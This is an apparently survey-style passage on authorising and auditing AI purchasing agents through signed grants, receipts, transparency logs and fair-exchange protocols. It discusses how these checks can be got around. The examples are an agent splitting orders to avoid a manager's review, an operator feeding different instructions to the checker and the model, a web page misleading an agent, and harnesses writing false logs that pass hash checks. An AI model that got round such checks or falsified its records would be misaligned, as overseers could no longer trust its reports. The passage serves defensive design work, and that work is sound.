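Kroehl's format fixes the agent's limits but not the instructions the operator gives the language model. The operator might at first instruct the agent to choose the lowest total price, and later to prefer one supplier whenever that supplier's price is within 5% of the lowest. If that supplier pays the operator a commission, the firm loses money on many orders even though the agent never breaches the grant.

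Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, tries to make such a change detectable. His "delegation receipt" is a grant, not a receipt for an action. It comes about as follows:

1. The operator shows the firm its instructions, the permissions it wants and the period.
2. Someone at the firm reviews them and signs a document with the firm's key. It contains the permitted and forbidden actions, prohibitions that the operator can't override, the period, and a hash of the instructions. It can also include a hash that identifies the model and its settings.
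3. An append-only log records the signed document, with the time from an outside timestamp service, and returns a proof of inclusion.
4. The agent may start only once that proof has arrived.

The firm has to log the grant before the agent acts. Otherwise, someone with the firm's key could respond to a bad order by writing a backdated grant that permits it. The log entry shows that the grant existed before the agent acted, so the firm can't easily disown it, but the entry doesn't show that the firm issued no other grants.

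Before each action, software hashes the operator's current instructions and compares the result with the hash that the firm signed. If the operator has added the supplier preference, the hashes differ, and the software refuses the action, logs the failure and alerts the firm. The firm has to sign a new document before the agent can continue. Correcting a spelling mistake has the same effect. People who have to sign after every small edit will probably stop reading what they sign. Nelson describes a similar fatigue in users who get many small approval requests from an operator.

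The bigger weakness is that the check works only if the checking software receives the same instructions as the model. An operator that runs both could give the old text to the software and the new text to the model, and the hashes would match. Nelson acknowledges that a compromised system could ignore the check. He proposes running the agent in protected hardware that can prove which software is running, and adding controls in the operating system. His prototype only simulates the hardware. In the first version of the paper, from April, Nelson claimed that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party". In the June version, he claims only that it reduces reliance on the operator, which is more accurate.

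The format also has no field for a sum of money. Permissions pair an operation with a resource, such as "write" with "orders". The firm could put its 5,000-euro limit in the operator's instructions, where the hash would protect the wording. However, the standard checks would not compare orders with the limit.

Nelson requires a sub-agent to receive strictly fewer permissions than its parent, whereas Kroehl also accepts equal ones. But Nelson's verifier compares an agent's permissions only with those of its immediate parent, so it can miss a violation earlier in the chain. Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly lets a sub-agent order chemicals, and the sub-agent passes that permission to another agent. When that agent places an order, Nelson's verifier compares its permissions with the sub-agent's and finds no violation. Kroehl's verifier would check every link and reject the chain.

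Nelson describes the protocol as an individual submission, meaning his own proposal and not the work of an IETF group. Version 10, dated 13 June 2026, expires on 15 December unless a newer version replaces it. The implementation it lists is an alpha prototype from his own company, Authproof.

### Who can check a grant, and how it narrows

Other formats differ mainly in who can check a grant without a network connection and how an agent passes on part of its authority.

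**OAuth** is the standard behind most requests to let one app use another. A server issues a token. If the token is signed, a recipient can check it offline with the server's public key; otherwise, the recipient has to ask the server. When an agent delegates, the server can exchange the agent's token for a narrower one. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), a draft extension, points out that the standard for these exchanges doesn't define a verifiable record of several delegations in a row.

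Several proposals are meant to fill such gaps. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a signed record for each step. *The Mandate JWT (MJWT) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) would tie a credential to one resource and one human principal. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) covers individual actions. A person approves each action, the approval works only once, and anyone can verify the resulting receipt offline.

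**Macaroons**, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let whoever holds a token narrow it without asking anyone. They use HMAC, a hash that also needs a secret key. Marketplace A picks a secret $K$ and a token number $n$, and each holder can add a condition $c_i$:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The firm adds "at most 5,000 euros", the agent adds "at most 2,000 euros", and the sub-agent receives the conditions with $s_2$. The sub-agent can't remove the agent's condition, because it would need $s_1$ and can't compute that from $s_2$. If the agent had added "at most 6,000 euros" instead, the limit of 5,000 would still apply, because every condition must hold.

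However, the marketplace needs $K$ to check the token, and anyone with $K$ could have forged the whole token. A macaroon can therefore help the marketplace stop an order, but it can't prove to an outsider that the firm authorised one.

**Biscuit** also supports adding conditions to a token, but it uses public-key signatures, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token. Its conditions are written in a small logic language, which makes them more flexible than AAE's rules. Kroehl lists such policies as something his system doesn't yet support. **UCAN** works more like Kroehl's delegation chain, in which each party signs a grant for the next.

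**AP2**, Google's payment protocol, uses signed mandates. The user can sign limits in advance, and a later mandate specifies a particular purchase within them. AP2 has a narrower purpose than the other formats, but it suits the firm's spending limits well.

| Format | Who can check it offline | How authority narrows | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Anyone with the server's public key, if the token is signed | The server issues a narrower token | Established standard; *OAuth Chain Delegation* was due to expire on 18 September, and McGuinness's draft is due to expire on 29 October |
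| AAE | Anyone with the whole chain and the signers' public keys | Each grant must fit within the one before | Draft, version 02 |
| Delegation Receipt Protocol | Anyone with the grants and the operator's current instructions | Each grant must permit less than its parent | Draft, version 10, with an alpha prototype |
| Macaroons | Only holders of the secret key | Holders add conditions | Research design with several implementations and no formal standard |
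| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Holders add signed conditions | Open specification with software libraries |
| UCAN | Anyone with the whole chain and the signers' public keys | Each grant can only keep or reduce the authority | Community specification |
| AP2 | Anyone with the signers' public keys | From general limits to one purchase | Published protocol, version 0.2 |

Formats with public-key signatures are better for parties that distrust one another, because a supplier or a court can check the grant without being able to forge it.

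### Deciding whether a grant was still valid

An offline check can't show whether the firm has cancelled a grant since signing it. Kroehl lets the issuer put a web address in the grant where a marketplace must check for cancellation. If the marketplace gets no clear answer, it must normally refuse the order. But version 02 postpones these lookups until verifiers have a safe way to make outgoing requests. Until then, conforming software rejects every grant that contains such an address.

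This is why the firm's grant has no such address and lasts only 12 hours. If the firm decides to withdraw the grant at 14:00 but can't reach the marketplaces directly, the agent can keep buying until 18:00.

Nelson puts cancellations on the same log as the grants. Actions taken before a cancellation's logged time remain valid, and later ones must fail. A verifier in offline mode does not check for cancellations, but the firm can mark a grant as unsuitable for offline use.

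The two drafts also differ on what happens to sub-agents when a grant is cancelled. Under Kroehl's rules, a marketplace that knows the firm has cancelled the purchasing agent's grant must refuse the sub-agent too. Nelson's draft lets whoever cancels a grant choose whether to cancel the grants below it as well.

Suppose the log shows a cancellation at 14:00. The marketplace's clock recorded a disputed order at 13:58, but the firm says it came at 14:03. Neither clock can prove when the agent signed the order, but outside evidence can narrow the range. The agent must have signed no earlier than 13:57 if its signature covers a random value that an independent service first published then, and no later than 13:59 if a timestamp service recorded the signed order at that time.

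Call these bounds $t^-$ and $t^+$. For a grant that runs from $b$ to $e$ and that the firm cancelled at $r$, the order was valid if

$$b \le t^- \quad\text{and}\quad t^+ < \min(e, r),$$

and invalid if $t^+ < b$ or $t^- > \min(e, r)$. With bounds of 13:57 and 13:59, the order was valid whatever the two clocks showed. With bounds of 13:57 and 14:02, the evidence doesn't decide. The parties then need a rule that they agreed beforehand, for example that the firm pays for orders up to five minutes after a cancellation and the marketplace bears the loss after that.

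The random value in Kroehl's key check gives some protection, since the marketplace rejects a response if its timestamp is too far from the marketplace's own clock. But the marketplace issues the value and controls the clock, so the firm has little reason to accept either as proof.

Nelson prefers the log's time to any party's own clock and recommends a tolerance of up to five minutes between clocks. But the short list of checks in his draft compares the permitted period with the log's timestamp, while the detailed algorithm uses the current time. Two verifiers could therefore disagree about an order placed just after 18:00.

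The marketplace can also follow the rules and still accept an order under a grant that is no longer valid. By default, Nelson allows a verifier to rely on cancellation data up to an hour old, so at 14:40 the marketplace could accept an order based on data from 13:50, even though the grant was no longer valid by then. To prove that it followed the rules, the marketplace must have kept the data it used, with a timestamp it could not have written itself.

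### Orders that fit the letter but not the purpose

The workshop needs twelve pumps at 600 euros each, or 7,200 euros in total. The agent places two orders for six pumps, ten minutes apart, with the same approved supplier. Each order comes to 3,600 euros and the month's total is still far below 20,000, so every check passes.

Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on why the firm set the limit at 5,000 euros. If the firm wanted a manager to look at larger purchases, splitting the order avoided that review. If it only wanted to limit the loss from one failed delivery, two deliveries may be acceptable. The signed number is the same in both cases. Kroehl's format has a field for the purpose, but the field is for people who read the logs and has no effect on the verdict.

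The firm could treat all orders to one supplier within a week as a single order. That would catch this split, but it would also block a legitimate reorder after a pump broke down. The agent could still divide the purchase between two suppliers.

Nelson bans ordinary language from permissions because a phrase such as "manage email" doesn't define a fixed set of operations. The ban makes the check predictable, but someone still has to translate what the firm wants into a list of permitted operations. Nelson gives the example of a user who lets an agent write to a calendar without meaning to let it delete every event.

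His partial remedy is a trial run in which the agent works with fake data while software records each operation it attempts. A person then reviews the resulting list of permissions. This should prevent the firm from granting access that the agent never needs. But the list reflects what the agent did in the trial, not what the firm wants. If no purchase in the trial exceeds 5,000 euros, nobody will see how the agent handles a larger one. Nelson also offers a mode that approves the list automatically, which removes the human review that the trial was supposed to inform.

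The firm can at least write down its reason before any dispute. It could add to the operator's instructions that purchases above 5,000 euros need a manager's approval and that the agent must not split them. The marketplaces would still accept both orders for six pumps, but the operator could no longer argue that the firm had never objected to splitting.

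## Who writes the record of what the agent did

The firm also needs a record of the order to show that it broke the grant, and the value of that record depends on who wrote it. A signed statement is most convincing as evidence against its signer. If marketplace A signs a statement that it accepted an order for 4,000 euros, it cannot easily deny that later. The same statement is weak evidence that the firm's agent placed the order, because A could have written it without receiving an order.

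### Five possible writers

| Writer | What it observes | What a false record could achieve | Whose compromise makes the record worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its instructions, its reasoning and the calls it makes | Hide the operator's mistakes | The agent or the operator |
| The operator's gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | Hide overspending or a secret commission | The operator |
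| The marketplace | The request that arrives and its own response | Invent an order, raise a price or deny a sale | The marketplace |
| Agent and marketplace jointly | What both of them saw | Deceive the firm, if both take part | Both together |
| An independent witness | Usually only what others send it, and when | Favour whoever pays the witness | The witness, for the facts that only it confirms |

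The agent's log is the only record that can explain why the agent chose a supplier. Operators already collect such logs with products like Langfuse and LangSmith, mainly to find faults. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that the same code that misbehaves also writes the log. If a malicious web page misleads the agent, its log may be wrong too, and the operator can rewrite the log before the firm sees it. A signature from the agent doesn't help much, because the operator controls the key. The log is still good evidence against the operator if it shows an order placed with an unapproved supplier.

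A gateway like Muruaga's is harder for a misled agent to corrupt, and it can record the orders it blocked, which never reach a marketplace. But the operator still controls it. A proxy run by the firm would sit at the same point on the network and give the firm a much better record. Li and Xia similarly argue that in any system, whatever its layout, independence depends on who controls the keys, the original records and the rules.

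The marketplace knows what order it received and what it did in response. It has no part in the operator's business, so a faulty agent can't change its records. But it doesn't know what the firm asked for, and it may have reasons to lie. For example, it could invent orders if it earns a fee on each sale.

When both sides must sign a record, neither can invent an order alone. In the system Kroehl describes, both parties to a transaction sign a joint record, and the system anchors it on a blockchain. His company runs the registry that turns these records into trust scores, but anyone with the signers' public keys can check the records. Joint signing fails if the operator and the marketplace share a commission and lie together. Either side can also prevent a record from existing by refusing to sign.

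An independent witness avoids some of these conflicts of interest but rarely sees the transaction. A timestamp service can confirm that an order existed at 10:02, but not whether the pumps left the warehouse. A witness that relayed every message could confirm more, but it would also have access to every supplier and price, which would bring back the problems of a provider that everyone has to trust.

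### What existing designs are good for

Figuera surveyed several systems that produce signed records for agents. Some work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The table shows each system's status on 30 May 2026.

| Design | Who signs | Public log | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent platform | No | A portable account of the platform's own actions |
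| Agent Passport System | The agent | No | Tying an action to a particular agent's key |
| Pipelock | A separate process that the operator runs | No | Records that a misled agent can't rewrite |
| Farley's draft standard | Whoever runs the proxy | No | Records of permitted and refused requests |
| AgentROA | The operator's outgoing gateway | Yes | Records that the operator can't quietly change later |
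| Attested Intelligence | The operator's proxy | No, but it produces linked records for offline checks | Audits in regulated industries |
| Signet | The MCP server, alongside the agent's side | No | Calls that both sides confirm |
| Sello | The service that receives the request | Yes | Checking an operator that the customer doesn't trust |

Most of these designs put the signing key on the operator's side. That suits an operator investigating its own agent or showing an auditor how its controls worked, but not a firm that suspects the operator. AgentROA's log limits later changes to a record, but the operator can still log a false one.

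Signet is closer to what the firm needs. Since version 0.4, the MCP server has signed its responses with its own key, and version 0.10 added encryption. Figuera still gives Signet no credit in his comparison for signatures by the receiving service, which seems too harsh given his own description of Signet. The more important differences are that Signet had no public log and that its encryption key came from the signing identity, so the customer had no separate key.

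### How Sello works

In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the receiving service writes the record. He compares it to Apple's Find My network, in which iPhones that pass a lost tag send encrypted reports that only the tag's owner can read. In the purchasing example, the marketplace is the receiving service and the firm corresponds to the tag's owner.

The record comes about as follows:

1. The firm creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public key goes into the agent's authorisation token, which the token's issuer signs.
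2. The agent sends the token to marketplace A with its order. A verifies the issuer's signature and reads the firm's public key. If the operator has replaced that key with its own, the signature no longer matches.
3. A accepts the order or refuses it.
4. A writes a short record with the type of action, the result and the time. The record contains hashes of the order and the response, and A can add other fields.
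5. A encrypts the record with the firm's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key. A header that anyone can read identifies A's key, the log and the hash of the token.
6. A sends the result to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

To read the record, the firm hashes its copy of the token and searches the log for entries with that hash. It confirms that each entry names the log it came from and checks the inclusion proof against a root that independent witnesses have also signed. It then looks up A's public key in a registry, verifies A's signature and decrypts the record. If any of these checks fails, the receipt is invalid.

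The operator can't forge such a receipt without A's private key or read one without the firm's. But an operator that issued its own tokens could insert its own encryption key, so the firm needs to sign the tokens itself or use an issuer that the operator doesn't control.

The standard fields also leave out the price, which the firm badly wants to know. A hash of the order is useful only to someone who has the order, and the operator may be withholding it. To add up its spending, the firm would need the marketplaces to put the amount in one of the optional fields.

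Encryption doesn't hide everything from competitors either. Anyone with the token can compute its hash and find all the matching entries. If the agent uses the same token at both marketplaces, A can count the receipts B has issued, although it can't read them. The firm could avoid this by issuing a separate token for each marketplace.

Encryption also makes disputes harder. Because A signed the encrypted text, the firm has to prove to a court what that text says. It could do so by revealing its private key, for example, but that would make its other receipts readable too. Figuera suggests a future version that also encrypts each receipt for a regulator, who could then read it without the firm's help.

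Sello still requires some central trust. Its registry of service keys is a file that one organisation signs, and that organisation could list a false key for A. Figuera calls the file a temporary solution and expects later versions to use an established identity system.

### Why the log's clock decides

Suppose a thief copies A's signing key at 09:00 and A revokes it effective 12:00. At 15:00 the thief signs a false receipt and dates it 08:30. If the firm relied on the receipt's date, it would accept the forgery, because the key was still valid at 08:30.

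Sello goes by the time at which the log added the entry. If $r$ is the time of revocation, the firm accepts a receipt only if

$$t_{\text{log}} < r.$$

The thief can write any date in the receipt but can't backdate its entry in the log. The firm rejects the forgery because the log added it at 15:00. Genuine receipts from before 12:00 remain valid, so A can revoke a key without replacing its entire history. Figuera presents this rule as new, though Nelson's protocol treats cancelled grants in much the same way.

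The rule leaves some forgeries undetected. A false receipt that the thief logged at 10:00 passes because A hadn't yet revoked the key. Sello also lets the firm use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so the firm might accept the 15:00 forgery until it downloads a new copy. A genuine receipt can also fail if A signed it at 11:59 and it entered the log at 12:01.

A could try to fix the first problem by backdating the revocation to 09:00, but that would also cancel the genuine receipts from those three hours. Backdating would also let a dishonest marketplace disown an embarrassing receipt by claiming that someone stole its key just before the receipt was signed. The registry should therefore record both when A reported the theft and when A says it happened, and the parties should agree in advance who bears any loss between those two times.

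### Cheap to produce, with little reason to do so

Figuera tested the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop during ordinary use. The log was a mock version inside the same program, so no data crossed a network. After a warm-up, he ran ten batches of 1,000 receipts.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---:|
| Size of the signed, encrypted receipt | 467 bytes |
| Median time to create a receipt | 0.45 ms |
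| Median time to verify a receipt | 0.28 ms |
| 99th percentile, creation | 1.53 ms |
| 99th percentile, verification | 1.03 ms |

A receipt is the same size for an order of one pump or a thousand, because it holds only hashes of the order and response. Optional fields would make it larger. At these speeds, a marketplace that handled 1,000 orders a second would use about 0.45 seconds of processor time per second on receipts. The firm could check 100,000 of them in roughly 32 seconds.

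The figures don't include the time a real log takes to receive and add an entry. Figuera recommends doing this in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait. A marketplace that follows this advice completes the sale before publishing any evidence, and might never publish any.

He also acknowledges that Sello can't detect collusion. If A and the operator agree to report a false price, A's signature will still be valid. Other services involved in the purchase might contradict that price, for example a payment company that charged a different amount, but that is only a possible clue.

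A can also issue a second receipt for a single order. Sello treats two receipts as duplicates if the service's key, the token, the type of action, the hashes and the time to the nearest second all match. But A writes the time, so it can change the time on the copy by a second and make one order look like two. This would be harder if the agent signed each order with a unique number, because A couldn't produce a second signed order.

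The larger obstacle is that no service had adopted Sello, by Figuera's account. A marketplace that did so would be paying to produce evidence against itself, and nobody requires it to. Figuera hopes that regulation, payment systems or customers' willingness to pay more for trustworthy service will change this. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but an agent that buys pumps probably isn't high-risk. Payment systems seem more promising for the firm, because its payment provider could refuse to settle an order that has no receipt.

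### Who signs last

A receipt from the marketplace covers only half of what the parties may need to prove. *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols* (Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou, 2002) distinguishes evidence of origin, which the receiver of a message needs, from evidence of receipt, which the sender needs. Marketplace A wants the agent's signature on the order, and the firm wants A's signature confirming receipt.

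One party has to sign first, and the other can then wait to see whether the deal favors it. Suppose the agent signs an order for six pumps at 600 euros each and A doesn't reply. If the market price rises to 700 euros the next day, A can deny that the order ever arrived. If it falls to 500, A can produce the order and demand 3,600 euros. If A signs first, the agent can do the same by keeping A's confirmation and withholding its own signature.

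More messages don't solve this. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, explain a proof that they credit to Even and Yacobi in 1980, and to which Pagnia and Gärtner also devoted a report in 1999. Assume that two parties can always exchange their signatures fairly without outside help. In each round, the agent sends a message and A replies. Let $n$ be the round in which the agent first has everything it needs from A. Since A doesn't trust the agent, it takes part in round $n$ only if it already got what it needed in an earlier round:

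$$n' < n.$$

But then A could have stopped after round $n'$ holding the agent's signature while the agent still had no usable confirmation, so the exchange wasn't fair. Acknowledging the confirmation, or acknowledging that acknowledgement, only moves the problem to a different message.

Waiting for a fixed time doesn't solve it either, because A's silence may only mean the network is slow. Randomised protocols can reduce the advantage, but they need many messages and usually assume that both sides have similar computing power. A later paper, *On solving fair exchange and related distributed problems in Byzantine environments*, extends the result to larger groups, showing that no solution exists unless there is an identified participant that everyone can trust beforehand.

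### How a third party can help

The third party can have a very small job. In Zhou and Gollmann (1996), *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, it handles a key without seeing the message. Applied to the pumps, the protocol works like this:

1. The agent encrypts the order with a fresh key. It signs the encrypted order along with a label for this exchange, and sends both to A, which can't read the order yet.
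2. A signs a receipt for the encrypted order and returns it.
3. The agent sends the key and the label to the third party.
4. The third party signs a statement that links the key to the agent, A and the label. It publishes the statement where both can fetch it.

A can now read the order. A's proof is the agent's signature and the published statement, and the agent's proof is A's receipt and the same statement. The third party completes both proofs at once by publishing the key, so the protocol avoids the argument about rounds, in which every message reaches only one side.

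Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked this reasoning with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their model has an unlimited number of parties, who can run many exchanges at once and abandon any of them. They proved that a judge who sees A's evidence can conclude that the agent sent the order. The agent's evidence proves only that A received the encrypted order and could have fetched the key. A might never have fetched it, so the parties should agree that publishing the key counts as delivery.

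The agent also chooses when to send the key. It could collect A's receipt in the morning, watch prices all day and complete the order only if they rise. A can limit this by putting a deadline in its receipt.

The 1996 protocol needs the third party for every order. *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) involves the third party only when one side can't get its evidence.

*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner) generalizes the same idea. Before a party hands over its signature, it sends an encrypted copy that only the third party can open. It also proves that the copy contains the right signature, without revealing the signature itself. If both sides then exchange their real signatures, the third party never hears about the order. If one side disappears, the other can ask the third party to supply the missing signature or cancel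 the exchange for both.

Earlier optimistic designs relied on time limits, which could leave one side waiting too long or expose the other to cheating. In this design, either side can end the exchange fairly at any time, as long as the third party eventually responds. It works with common signature systems unmodified, and a typical exchange takes a few rounds and a few kilobytes.

This role is much easier to fill than a central provider's. The firm and A could choose one third party while the firm and B choose another, and neither third party would decide who may trade. Each pair would still have to trust its third party to be honest and available. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) looks at using several arbiters so that less depends on any one of them.

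A transparency log could serve as the parties' third party for part of this job if they agreed that an order becomes binding only when the log contains both signatures. Sello doesn't work this way, because the marketplace alone decides whether to submit a receipt.

Pumps are harder to exchange fairly than signatures. Pagnia and colleagues point out that a third party can repair a broken exchange if it can produce the missing item or take back the one already delivered. It can produce a missing signature by decrypting it, but it has no way to produce a pump. A card payment, however, may be reversible for several weeks. Pagnia and colleagues recommend that the party whose item can be taken back go first, so the firm should pay by card and dispute the charge if the pump doesn't arrive.

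When neither remedy is possible, the parties may have to settle for what *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* calls weak fairness. The honest side can lose out at first, but it has enough evidence to put that right in a later dispute. This is probably good enough for most of the firm's orders, because if A fails to send a receipt, the firm can stop buying from A and its loss is limited to that order.

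### One receipt, six tests

Even an honest exchange doesn't determine what a receipt can be used for. Li and Xia distinguish six properties that people tend to combine when they call a record "verified". Suppose marketplace A signs a receipt for six pumps ordered from supplier S17 at 10:02 on 5 October 2026. The receipt gives the amount as "3.600" euros, meaning 3,600, but the agreed format uses a point for decimals, so the amount reads as 3.6 euros.

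| Test | What it asks | Result for this receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the receipt come from A? | Pass: A's key signed it |
| Integrity | Is the text unchanged since A signed it? | Pass |
| Semantic conformance | Do the fields and units follow the agreed format? | Fail: software reads the amount as €3.60 |
| Policy acceptability | Does the reader accept it under its own rules? | The accounting software rejects it, but the firm's rules let an employee accept it if the invoice matches |
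| Evidentiary sufficiency | Does it support the decision at hand? | With the invoice, it shows an order below €5,000; it doesn't show that the pumps arrived |
| Legal effect | What follows under the law or a contract? | Depends on the marketplace's terms and the applicable law |

A receipt can fail one test and still be useful. An employee who compares it with the invoice will see that A meant 3,600 euros, and a court might read it the same way. But a forged receipt could follow the format perfectly. Software that reports only "valid" or "invalid" doesn't show these differences to the person who has to decide whether to pay.

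The tests also depend on who is relying on the receipt and for what decision. The firm's accountants may accept A's signature alone, while its insurer might demand a delivery note from the supplier.

### Keeping several accounts together

To support all these decisions, Li and Xia propose a "trust-evidence envelope", a collection of signed statements about one action. Each statement keeps its own author, so the operator can't combine everyone's evidence into a single account that it controls. For the pumps, the envelope might contain the following:

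| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Manifest | The operator identifies the order, the parties and the purpose of the evidence |
| Authority | The firm supplies the grant |
| Decisions | The operator's gateway and marketplace A each record why they allowed the order |
| Execution | A records the sale, and the agent's software records its request |
| Status | The firm confirms that the grant was valid at 10:02 |
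| Disclosure | The operator gives an auditor a version without other suppliers' prices |
| Challenge or recovery | The firm disputes the amount, and A issues a correction |

The manifest never changes once other statements refer to it. Anyone who wants to correct it has to publish a new version that names the old one. Corrections to other statements work similarly. To correct a statement about the price, A adds a new statement and leaves the mistaken one in place. If the operator withholds a document, the envelope has to list that document as a gap, even if the envelope includes its hash.

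A verifier checks the manifest first, then the individual statements, and then whether the evidence supports the decision it has to make. It must check the grant's status both at 10:02 and today.

This structure could make false evidence look respectable, which Li and Xia call "evidence laundering". An operator could fill the envelope with consistent, correctly signed statements about a purchase that never happened. For any decision where this matters, they require some basis beyond the operator's own signature, such as a record from the marketplace, an outside assessment with stated limits, or a real chance for the other side to challenge the account.

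The envelope is still a proposal, and Li and Xia don't present a working system or test results. They describe a case it would have to handle, in which a customer's software reports that it blocked an action but the provider's system records that the action took effect. The envelope would keep both signed reports and, if the remaining evidence couldn't settle the matter, leave the contradiction visible for an adjudicator the parties had named in advance.

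## Altered, conflicting and missing records

An adjudicator can compare two contradictory reports only if both still exist in their original form. Someone with something to hide can alter a record, show different people different versions of it, or never create it. Alterations are the easiest to detect. Conflicting versions are discovered only if the people who hold them compare them, and missing records are the hardest to detect because there is nothing to compare.

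### When someone changes an entry

In the example of the six orders, which came to 23,000 euros against the firm's monthly limit of 20,000, the operator keeps the orders in a hash chain with links $h_1$ to $h_6$. To hide the breach, the operator changes order 4 from 4,000 euros to 1,000, which brings the total down to 20,000, and recomputes links $h_4$ to $h_6$.

The new chain is as consistent as the old one, so what the firm can detect depends on which link it already holds:

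| Link the firm holds | What it shows about the rewritten chain |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because the chain passes every check |
| $h_3$ | Orders 1 to 3 are unchanged, but order 4 could be anything |
| $h_5$ | At least one of the first five orders has changed |
| $h_6$ | At least one of the six orders has changed |

The firm also needs the operator to sign the link, because otherwise the operator can deny having sent it. If the operator must send a signed link every evening, it can still rewrite the current day's orders, but not earlier ones.

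*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a logging system for agents by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, because no later link depended on it. Putting the events into batches of 100, each with its own Merkle root, exposed changes to the last event too. However, the simulated attacker did not change the stored hashes, and someone who controls the whole log can recompute the hashes in a Merkle tree as easily as those in a chain.

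Safeguards against changing a record later don't help if the entry was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the software that runs tools for a language model and usually also writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

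### Two versions of one log

Suppose the operator now gives the firm a signed Merkle root every evening. Marketplace B wants to know that its sales are on record, so it gets one too. The operator can keep two logs, one for the firm that lists order 4 at 1,000 euros and one for B that lists it at 4,000. This is called equivocation, and each log passes every check that its recipient can make alone.

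A **consistency proof** stops the operator from rewriting either version later. It shows that a longer log begins with exactly the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the firm holds the root for six orders and the operator adds a seventh. The operator sends three hashes, $H_{1234}$, $H_{56}$ and $H_7$, and the firm computes

$$\text{old root} = H(H_{1234} \,\|\, H_{56}), \qquad \text{new root} = H(H_{1234} \,\|\, H(H_{56} \,\|\, H_7)).$$

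If the results match the two roots the operator signed, the first six orders are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) shows that a proof for $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or 21 for a million entries.

The operator can still supply valid consistency proofs for each version, but it has to keep the two versions apart permanently, because once they differ at order 4, no later root can be consistent with both. If the firm and B compare signed roots for the same number of orders and the roots differ, they have proof that will convince anyone. If their roots cover different numbers of orders, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it can't produce. Its failure to answer is weaker evidence, because its server might be down.

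Comparing roots in this way is called **gossip**. The firm and B could do it by email. It is harder in a large market because the people who hold roots may not know one another, and asking about an operator's log reveals that you deal with that operator. Laurie and colleagues did not define how gossip should work and left it as a subject for research. They concluded that without gossip, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

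With **witness co-signing**, the users don't have to make the comparison themselves. Figuera traces the idea to CoSi, a protocol from 2016. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log. The log sends the witness each new root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof is valid. The firm and B accept a root only if at least $k$ of $n$ agreed witnesses have signed it.

An honest witness never signs two conflicting roots. If $f$ witnesses are dishonest and sign both, the two roots can collect at most $(n-f) + 2f$ signatures between them. They need $2k$, so the operator can deceive the firm and B only if

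$$f \ge 2k - n.$$

If three of five witnesses must sign the log, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting versions signed. If four must sign, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but two offline witnesses can then delay the log. The witnesses see only hashes, so they don't learn prices and can't tell whether an order is real.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known logs of this kind record website certificates. A certificate ties a website's name to a public key, and browsers accept certificates from many issuers, called certificate authorities. In 2011 attackers compromised one of them, DigiNotar, which began issuing malicious certificates. According to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*, work on public logs started after that attack. Google engineers submitted a draft to the IETF in 2012, which led to the specification RFC 6962.

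The system works as follows:

1. A certificate authority, or anyone else, submits a certificate to a log.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. The website presents the certificate with its timestamps. Browsers can refuse certificates that have none.
4. Monitors, often on behalf of website owners, download every new entry and look for certificates that the owner never requested.
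5. Auditors ask the log for inclusion proofs for timestamps they have seen, and for consistency proofs between roots. A timestamp whose certificate never appears in the log is signed evidence against the log.

The log doesn't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate. It may serve a root as old as the promised period, so a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice that period before a monitor can find it. For a 24-hour period, that is two days.

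Google's browser, Chrome, introduced the requirement gradually. *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a blog post by the certificate reseller Certera, dates it to 2015 for certificates with extended identity checks and to April 2018 for the other types. There were few logs at first, and Google required every certificate to be in at least one that it ran itself. A system meant to reduce trust in single companies therefore relied heavily on Google for years. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reported that Google dropped the rule only in April 2022.

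Certificate Transparency logs have recently moved to a cheaper design, static logs. The first of these, Tuscolo, costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to the newsletter Feisty Duck. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt planned to close its older logs to new entries on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). It now runs only static logs. Chrome at first accepted static logs only alongside an older one. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) proposed ending that condition in *Discussion*, a post for the Chrome team. Version 2.0 of the specification officially replaced RFC 6962 in 2021 but still has experimental status.

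On 1 June 2026, DigiCert, a large certificate authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging, because Chrome's rules now require authorities to log every public website certificate. Google also plans a new kind of certificate, built around Merkle trees, for a list of issuers whose certificates are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google will invite existing log operators to help with the launch.

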